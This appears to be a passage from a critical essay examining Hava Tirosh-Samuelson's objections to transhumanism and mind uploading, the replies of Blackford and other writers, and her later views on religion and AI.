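Mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer, is a separate project with a different scientific basis. Its goal is cybernetic immortality. Tirosh-Samuelson takes her account from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who imagines a scan that captures all the important details of a brain and recreates its state in a more powerful computer, probably around the late 2030s. The resulting "software-based humans" would live on the Web and project bodies when they wanted them, as holograms or swarms of tiny robots. Kurzweil calls this spiritual. He concedes that information survives only while someone finds it relevant and can still read it.

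Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish philosophy, compares transhumanism with the thought of Maimonides, who died in 1204. Maimonides followed Aristotle in understanding God as a mind that eternally thinks itself, and he hoped that the most perfect human minds would go on thinking without a body after death. She argues that this does not make him the first transhumanist, because he kept human beings and God apart. He held that even Moses, the greatest of the prophets, was neither God nor an angel, and that Moses turned what he understood into laws for other people to live by. She says transhumanists want to erase this boundary by fusing people with intelligent machines.

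The history is the most original thing in this part of the chapter, but it does not establish her conclusion. Merging with a machine crosses the line between human and machine, and she needs a further argument to show that this is also the line between human and divine. Kurzweil, in a sentence she quotes, says that evolution moves toward God "although never quite reaching this ideal". Maimonides is also an awkward ally for someone who defends embodiment, the claim that a person is a living body and not a mind that happens to occupy one. He hoped for an immortality without a body, whereas the kind Kurzweil describes would let people choose among several bodies.

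Tirosh-Samuelson next objects that each person is unique and cannot be reduced to a pattern of information. She says that thinkers raised this point in the thirteenth-century debate over Maimonides, and that the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas developed it. For Levinas, moral obligation begins when we meet the face of another person, whom nobody can fully turn into an object of knowledge. She fears that contemporary technology threatens to erase that face. In the online text, the note meant to support this passage looks like an unfinished reminder to explain Levinas.

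Uniqueness alone doesn't refute Kurzweil, because a pattern can be unique, as a fingerprint is. He also wants to preserve the personal detail that a mind absorbed in eternal truths might lose. Levinas gives Tirosh-Samuelson a better argument, that a complete record of a woman is not the same as the woman who can make a claim on others. But Levinas was describing how people ought to meet one another. His account of the face doesn't settle the disputed question of whether an upload could make such a claim.

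She borrows the theologian Ted Peters's charge that uploading revives an old belief in a disembodied soul. He objects on scientific grounds that minds are embodied and perhaps even communal. She adds that transhumanists treat the body as an evil to fix, when they should see wisdom in its limits.

This charge fails if it means substance dualism, the view that the mind is a different kind of thing from matter and could exist without it. Kurzweil's pattern always needs a physical carrier, just as a novel can move from paper to a hard drive but needs a copy somewhere to exist. A weaker version of the charge holds, because anyone who expects to move to a new carrier treats the old body as replaceable, and believers in embodiment deny that it is. Hunger, hormones and the fear of injury shape what a person cares about, so a being that could change its body at will might soon care about different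 things. Even if it began with all of the original person's memories, it could become someone that person would hardly recognise.

The charge against transhumanists' attitude to the body is less fair. More calls the body "marvelous yet flawed" and denies that transhumanists find it disgusting, and de Grey's whole programme aims to keep bodies going. IEET's *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same* argues that a person can be a transhumanist without favouring uploading. In the survey that Hughes reported, 78 per cent would consider uploading, but the question presented it as the only way to continue as a conscious person.

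The transhumanists in *H±* disagree about what uploading would achieve. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt expects software to build a "mindclone" from a record of someone's thoughts and character. IEET lists her contribution to the 2009 exchange as "From Mind Loading to Mind Cloning". She calls the units of this record "bemes", by analogy with genes. Rothblatt (2006) predicts that real death will become rare as bemes live on in virtual form or in new bodies. Hiscott's *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones* quotes her as saying that mindclones are persons in every way "except they don't have a body". Tirosh-Samuelson would have found better evidence of dualism in Rothblatt than in Kurzweil, though a mindclone still depends on a physical computer.

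Michael LaTorra, a Zen priest and transhumanist, says in *Transhumanism: Threat or Menace?* (2009) that consciousness is a process and cannot move from one place to another like an object. Uploading resembles copying a file, which leaves two copies. This is a more serious problem for cybernetic immortality than dualism is. If a man of 80 has his brain scanned the day before he dies, his family may have a convincing copy to talk to, but it is far from obvious that he has escaped death.

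LaTorra does not quite follow his own argument to this conclusion. He thinks that a self is a pattern, that it continues by closely resembling its earlier states, and that it could run in a machine. By that test, the copy has a good claim to be the man who died. So he and Rothblatt both expect a conscious copy, but they leave unsettled whether the original would survive through it. Transhumanists had heard the case against uploading from critics before this exchange. One critic says in The New Atlantis that he presented it at a transhumanist conference in 2003.

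Tirosh-Samuelson's last objection to uploading comes from Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian and computer scientist. She argues that even a successful upload would bring only a very long life, whereas eternity in the religious sense is a different kind of existence. LaTorra agrees that a very long life is not eternal, writing that someone who had lived ten billion years could still die in the next hour. Herzfeld therefore shows that uploading is no substitute for what Jews and Christians hope for, but she gives no reason to deny a very long life to people who expect nothing else.

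### An ideal to follow

These objections rest on Tirosh-Samuelson's view of ideals. She says in the 2011 chapter that, as a Jew, she wants people to pursue the ideal but not to think they can achieve it. In her view, the hope of a perfected world gives life direction as long as people treat it as a goal to work toward. If they think they can build that world, she expects disaster, with past political utopias in mind. This is why transhumanist eschatology fills her with "horror and disgust", though she allows that the reaction may come from a failure of imagination.

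She finds the same suspicion of utopias in Hans Jonas, who also gives her the deepest argument for mortality. Jonas argues that a living thing, unlike a stone, has to keep itself alive under the constant threat of death. Because it can lose its life, something matters to it, and Jonas calls mortality "the narrow gate" through which value entered an indifferent universe. He adds that death is the counterpart of birth, which brings new people with new ideas.

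The argument about value shows only that living things must be able to die, and de Grey's patients still could. The argument about birth is much better. If hardly anyone died, people could have very few children without crowding the planet, so fewer and fewer people would be seeing the world for the first time. Bailey says that the young need not wait for the old to leave, citing Bill Gates, who founded Microsoft at 20 instead of trying to take over IBM. That answers a worry about careers but not Jonas's argument, which is about how few people would be born. Tirosh-Samuelson gives Jonas's argument one sentence, and it deserved several pages.

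Jonas's case against genetic engineering is more cautious. He thought many of its aims were frivolous, such as better looks or social success. He worried about heritable changes because people could not reverse them or foresee how far their effects would reach. He opposed removing "bad" genes from the whole population because a species needs variety and nobody knows what apparently useless genes may do. He also held that nobody has a standard for improving on nature, or a firm line between therapy and enhancement. Tirosh-Samuelson repeats this last point with approval, but it is also a problem for her, because she needs some line of that kind to welcome cures and refuse redesign.

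More had already answered the charge of utopianism in *True Transhumanism* (2009), his reply to Don Ihde. He says that transhumanists want continual improvement, "not perfection or paradise", and that he coined the word "extropia" as an alternative to a static utopia. It names an "ever-distant goal" that people move toward but never reach. Tirosh-Samuelson describes an ideal in much the same way. Two years later she still wrote that transhumanism "mistakenly believes that the ideal is realizable in the present", even though her chapter lists "perpetual progress" among More's principles.

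Her charge does fit some of the others. More admits that some believers in a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence may be prone to magical thinking, and de Grey promises a "fountain of youth". Against More she would need to argue instead that people who must always improve can never be content with what they are. Her remarks about the obsession with performance could support that argument. In *Hyperagency and Hope* (2009), More accuses critics such as Kass and Fukuyama of idolizing natural limits, including mortality. That is too harsh on Tirosh-Samuelson, who accepts many medical victories over nature, though she does tend to find wisdom in whatever limits medicine has not yet removed.

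She proposes that people should live, age and die with dignity instead of waging war on ageing. Living with dignity, for her, means decent work, family life and public space, an end to poverty and exploitation, and an upbringing that teaches the young humility and responsibility for later generations. Ageing with dignity requires care for the whole person in a health system not driven by insurers' finances. It draws on exercise and diet, but also on the arts and old books such as Ecclesiastes. She accepts that death isn't pretty but denies that it has to be humiliating, and she looks to palliative care and the hospice movement to help people die with dignity.

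Almost none of Tirosh-Samuelson's proposals conflict with transhumanism, and a country could fund both hospices and de Grey's research on mice. She disagrees with transhumanists about priorities, arguing that people should not put their efforts into re-engineering cells to postpone ageing indefinitely. De Grey would reply that every year of delay means more deaths, because age-related causes account for about two-thirds of deaths worldwide. But her proposals would help people who are old now, while the evidence from mice suggests that his treatments will come too late for most of them.

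## How did transhumanists and other readers respond?

Nobody in *H±* replies directly to Tirosh-Samuelson, whose chapter is not part of the book's paired exchanges. The closest thing to a reply is Russell Blackford's *On "Engaging Transhumanism"* (2008), a blog post about her 2008 editorial. Blackford is an Australian philosopher who edits the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* and feels ambivalent about calling himself a transhumanist. Her chapter does not cite him and grew mostly out of her 2007 essay, so its differences from the editorial may have nothing to do with his post.

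### Blackford's objections

Blackford thinks the editorial begins well, by describing transhumanism as "a cluster of futuristic scenarios". He complains that Tirosh-Samuelson then reduces the cluster to one scenario, in which people enhance themselves through bioengineering and then defeat death by moving their minds into machines. He concedes that many enthusiasts on the internet may believe this, but others in the movement doubt that uploading will ever work, or that anyone would survive it. He overlooks her remark that members of the World Transhumanist Association disagree about what transhumanism means, but his complaint is fair because she soon forgets that remark.

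In the 2011 chapter, Tirosh-Samuelson writes that transhumanists "do not speak in one voice" and discusses the very different views of More, Moravec and the writer Robert Pepperell, but she still judges "the transhumanist project" as a whole. Blackford objected to this kind of criticism in *Trite Truths About Technology* (2009), his reply to Peters. He argued that a critic may attack the movement's essential idea or one thinker's position, but should not combine several writers into a single view, refute it and claim to have refuted transhumanism. The chapter comes close to doing this. It draws on Bostrom for the transhumanist view of human nature, More for happiness, de Grey for ageing and Kurzweil for immortality, and never shows that any one person holds all four views.

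But Blackford's alternative makes the movement too easy to defend. He says its essential idea is that, within limits that need investigation, it is desirable to use technology to enhance human capacities. Someone who approved of a safe memory pill for healthy students could agree with that and still reject the pursuit of immortality. The two sides also argue mostly about those limits. Tirosh-Samuelson is entitled to criticise the more ambitious version, as long as she says who holds it.

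In the editorial she often failed to do that, because she relied so heavily on Simon Young's *Designer Evolution*. Blackford said she treated it as "a kind of bible of the movement", although most transhumanists he knew disliked it. One reader of his post had never heard of the book and asked why she had not used the Transhumanist Declaration or the movement's list of frequently asked questions. The chapter cites both, and presents Young's book as one of a few attempts at a transhumanist philosophy. By 2009 Blackford was kinder to Young and wrote in a note that he could not see that Young had misunderstood evolution. This judgment is generous, since Young calls human consciousness an "inevitable product of the evolutionary process" and Blackford denies that evolution has any inbuilt direction.

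The worst passage in the 2008 editorial also came from relying on Young. Tirosh-Samuelson wrote that transhumanism was critical of environmentalists and their resistance to heavy logging, industrial pollution and unrestricted consumerism. Blackford rightly replied that a person can favour human enhancement and still oppose the logging of old-growth forests. The passage does not appear in the chapter, where she attributes the rejection of "radical environmentalism" to Young alone.

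Tirosh-Samuelson's account of the singularity is worse in "Engaging Transhumanism" than it was in 2008. She said then that advocates use this name because the coming change will be "so unique". Blackford pointed out that the word comes from mathematics, that some people mean only a point beyond which nobody can foresee the future, and that other transhumanists doubt the whole idea. He was a little unfair, because she had also quoted the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge on a point where "our old models must be discarded". The chapter describes the singularity as a "rupture" that will end human existence and bring in a species of intelligent machines. She attributes this view to a group that includes Kurzweil, but later reports that he expects people to live on as software.

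Tirosh-Samuelson softened her position on religion somewhat. According to the editorial, transhumanism had no place for the God of traditional theism. Blackford, an outspoken atheist, answered that many religious beliefs are consistent with enhancing human capacities. In the chapter, she mentions the Mormon group and theologians who accept parts of the project, but she still calls transhumanism secular and says its leaders despise traditional religions.

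Tirosh-Samuelson revised her discussion of human nature least. In both texts she contrasts transhumanists, who consider it malleable, with evolutionary psychologists, who consider it largely fixed, though the chapter adds Buller's doubts. Blackford says a transhumanist can accept that people have an evolved nature and still want to alter it, while perhaps underestimating how hard that will be. He is right, because anyone who wants to change an inherited trait must believe that people have it. In his reply to Peters, he assumes that people evolved tendencies toward both self-interest and sympathy, and that no workable morality can ignore them.

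Tirosh-Samuelson had also accused transhumanists of an "acerbic, polemical style". Blackford's post, which calls her prose "horribly clunky", rather supports her on this.

### The missing transhumanists

Blackford complained instead, in *How to avoid a spiral of nonsense; or, the transhumanists strike back* (2009), that the Arizona project had spent large sums on studying transhumanism without flying a single transhumanist to Arizona or otherwise inviting one to take part. Vita-More found it curious that the critics had not simply emailed or called.

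This is true of the speakers at the April 2008 workshop, but Blackford's wording is too broad, because at least one transhumanist had attended an earlier event. LaTorra, who sat on the board of the World Transhumanist Association, thanked Tirosh-Samuelson for hosting the project's events and said he had been "privileged to attend" one in 2007, though he does not say that he spoke there. He adds that James Hughes had presented a paper "in the same venue" a year before Pickering, but he may mean the magazine's website rather than the university.

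More damagingly, LaTorra's reply shows that Pickering admitted he "knew almost nothing about this movement" before the invitation, and that he cited only one work about it, Tirosh-Samuelson's 2007 essay. Her summary was therefore the main evidence for his attack on transhumanism, so its mistakes matter more than they would in an ordinary introduction.

Hughes, a transhumanist, did later speak at Tirosh-Samuelson's workshop in Arizona in April 2012, and his paper appeared beside hers in the journal *Zygon* that December.

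Transhumanists still complain that critics misrepresent them. More accuses critics of building straw men in a series of essays on what transhumanism is not, which he presents as an update of his reply to Ihde in the 2008 exchange. His site, *Extropic Thoughts*, lists "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism", a September 2025 piece about the journalist Matt Taibbi and Aaron Kheriaty. In *Philosophies of Transhumanism*, Vita-More likewise blames critics' oversimplifications for persistent confusion about the movement's values.

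### Critics with other reasons

The other critics in *H±* share Tirosh-Samuelson's distrust of transhumanist optimism, but some of their arguments count against hers. Ihde thinks transhumanists believe in technology as people once believed in magic, and ignore the drawbacks of real devices. One of Ihde's examples, reported by Szymański, is an artificial leg, which lets a person walk but works less well than a natural leg and has no sense of touch. Ihde also says that only a third of some 1,500 predictions made between 1890 and 1940 came true. He concludes that people need not fear being replaced by machines. If he is right, Tirosh-Samuelson's horror at the posthuman future is out of proportion, and she would do better to worry about what the fantasy does to people now.

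Hayles objects that transhumanists discuss individuals apart from their social and economic setting. In Szymański's account, she faults Bostrom for wanting life-extending technology to be widely available without asking about overpopulation or resources. This fits with what Tirosh-Samuelson takes from Sarewitz. But Hayles also calls "technogenesis", the idea that human beings and their technology have always developed together, virtually irrefutable. That makes it harder to maintain Tirosh-Samuelson's contrast between slow, natural evolution and sudden technical interference. Hayles also credits transhumanists with asking where this shared development is heading.

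Dupuy is her closest ally. He writes about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which began in the 1940s. He thinks its founders undermined the humanism their ambitions seemed to express, because they explained thinking as a process that needs no thinking subject. He sees the same paradox in nanotechnology, where pride in human power leads to "the obsolescence of mankind". Tirosh-Samuelson has made obsolescence a main theme of her later work.

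Tirosh-Samuelson wants to protect human nature from change, whereas Pickering thinks transhumanists would change it too little. He admires the British cyberneticians because they rejected human exceptionalism, the belief that something sets people apart from animals and the rest of matter. They treated the brain as an organ for acting in the world, and some of them experimented with altered states of mind. He dislikes uploading because it would freeze one narrow idea of the self, when people could be exploring many. Tirosh-Samuelson summarises his paper respectfully in the editorial but doesn't mention their disagreement. LaTorra thought Pickering really shared the transhumanists' aims, and Žáčková agrees.

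Peters, a Lutheran theologian, bases his criticism on human sin. He thinks transhumanists trust in progress because they forget how reliably people put good inventions to bad uses, as the makers of computer viruses do. He says only God can bring about the final transformation they hope for. Tirosh-Samuelson shares his suspicion of utopias, but Peters is more welcoming to enhancement. He wants researchers to keep developing it while watching constantly for misuse.

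Blackford's reply lists six "trite truths" that he thinks transhumanists already know, including that inventions involve trade-offs, that predictions about them are unreliable, and that some people will use them out of malice. He answers the charge that transhumanists must believe in inevitable progress by arguing that someone can expect the future to grow out of the present by natural causes without expecting it to be better.

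He is less convincing about sin. He says that most computer users do not write viruses and regard those who do as pests. But a few virus writers can damage millions of machines, so the decency of everyone else is only partly reassuring. Walker's argument for creating posthumans, in the same book, starts from this danger.

Blackford has the stronger argument about whether religious people will obstruct transhumanists. Peters argues that they need not, quoting God's promises in Isaiah and Revelation to make new things. Blackford answers that the Catholic Church still opposes contraception, and that many religious leaders might regard enhancement as hubristic. Politically, it matters which of these leaders have influence, whatever the correct theology may be. Tirosh-Samuelson's charge of hubris suggests that Blackford's worry was reasonable.

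### The reviews

Žáčková considers the chapter a very good introduction to transhumanism, with references that will help newcomers, but complains that it argues too little for some familiar claims. These include claims about the widening gap between rich and poor and the unforeseeable results of new technology, and the use of evolution to show that enhancement is unnatural. She thinks the careless presentation makes serious problems look trivial.

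The criticism is fair, especially about inequality. Tirosh-Samuelson gives only half a sentence to the claim that technological change widens the gap between elites and people without access to the technology. Unequal access could make enhancement harmful even if every treatment worked, so it deserved at least as much space as the details of de Grey's treatments.

Szymański (2015) describes the chapter without assessing its arguments. Like Žáčková, he praises the book for letting advocates and critics argue with each other. Tirosh-Samuelson's chapter benefits least from this arrangement, because no one in the book answers her claims about happiness or ageing point by point.

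### Her later writing

In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) separates two strands of transhumanism that she had often conflated. One aims at human enhancement in the present and is "straightforwardly secular". The other anticipates cybernetic immortality and is full of religious themes, such as salvation and the end of the present world. She also discusses transhumanists who welcome religion, including Hughes, who urges the movement to talk with religious communities, and LaTorra, who proposes a new spirituality that draws on science. This answers much of Blackford's complaint that she had treated transhumanism as a single scenario hostile to religion.

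Tirosh-Samuelson's main claim is that transhumanism turns religious hopes into secular ones and looks to technology for salvation. She compares Kurzweil to the charismatic leader of a new religious movement. The comparison works for those who await the singularity, and Grassie makes a similar case in the last essay of *H±*. But she goes too far in concluding that transhumanism functions as a religion "by all measures". She lists ritual, prayer and belief in supernatural beings among the features of religion, yet admits that transhumanists have yet to develop rituals. She also describes the enhancement strand as not religious at all.

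By 2016 she was much harsher. In a lecture at the Chautauqua Institution in New York State, reported in The Chautauquan Daily's *Tirosh-Samuelson Isn't Down with Transhumanism*, she distinguished "horizontal" transcendence, which modestly improves human life, as spectacles do, from "vertical" transcendence, such as merging with machines, which would turn human beings into something else. This lets her welcome cures and reject redesigning human beings without relying on the difference between therapy and enhancement, but it leaves hard cases in the middle, such as a drug that gave everyone thirty more healthy years.

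She told the same audience that uploading would be suicide "in a sense", because the machine would not be the person who had entered it. She also said, wrongly, that transhumanists had only just begun to consider the dangers of technologies such as artificial intelligence. Blackford had already pointed to Bostrom's 2002 article on threats to human survival in his reply to Peters.

In 2022 she contributed "The Transhumanist Pied Pipers", a Jewish warning against false messianism, to *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics*, which Peters co-edited. She discussed the subject with him in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 6. Jewish?* (2023), where she was more careful about speaking for Judaism. In "Engaging Transhumanism" she had condemned endless life "from the vantage point of the Jewish tradition". In the discussion with Peters she offers "my understanding of the tradition", says other Jews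 may be more open to transhumanism, and acknowledges that some Jewish mystics imagined human beings becoming divine. She herself objects that transhumanists practise "techno-idolatry" by venerating things people have made.

In the interview she also gives a better argument against uploading than her earlier charge of dualism. She calls it incoherent because "to be 'me' requires a body", so whatever ran on the computer would only represent her. A believer in uploading would ask why a new or simulated body would not be enough, and she gives no answer. She also argues against much longer lives, saying that the Earth can barely sustain its present population, an objection that does not depend on religion.

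Her most recent statement, in Ted Peters's *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* (2026), is about AI. "I oppose AI", she writes, though she accepts that it has done good in medicine. She blames it for lost jobs, surveillance, loneliness, environmental damage and the power of a new class of technology oligarchs. She wants governments to regulate it carefully and tax technology companies, and wants compensation for people who have lost their livelihoods or whose work the companies used to train their systems. She cites the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who described a choice between humanism and "robotism" in 1955, and thinks his warning has come true.

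She also calls transhumanism "the ideology that gave us AI". Arvin Gouw, a medical researcher who co-edited the 2022 book, replies that she confuses AI, enhancement, transhumanism and posthumanism. A doctor who uses AI to diagnose cancer is not trying to replace humanity, and a device that helps a paralysed patient move is a treatment. Gouw adds that she criticises transhumanists for believing in inevitable progress while presenting destruction as almost equally inevitable. He also thinks she treats human nature as static, and that many of the harms she lists come from older problems such as concentrated wealth and weak regulation.

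Gouw is right about the confusion, which resembles the one Blackford found in 2008. But her history is doubtful, since she traces AI to the cybernetics of the 1950s, decades before More and others organised the transhumanist movement. She has better evidence that transhumanists influenced AI later, such as Kurzweil's job at Google, which she cited in her 2016 lecture. Her proposals do not depend on this history, however. An illustrator whose pictures a company used without permission has the same claim to payment whether or not the company's engineers were transhumanists.
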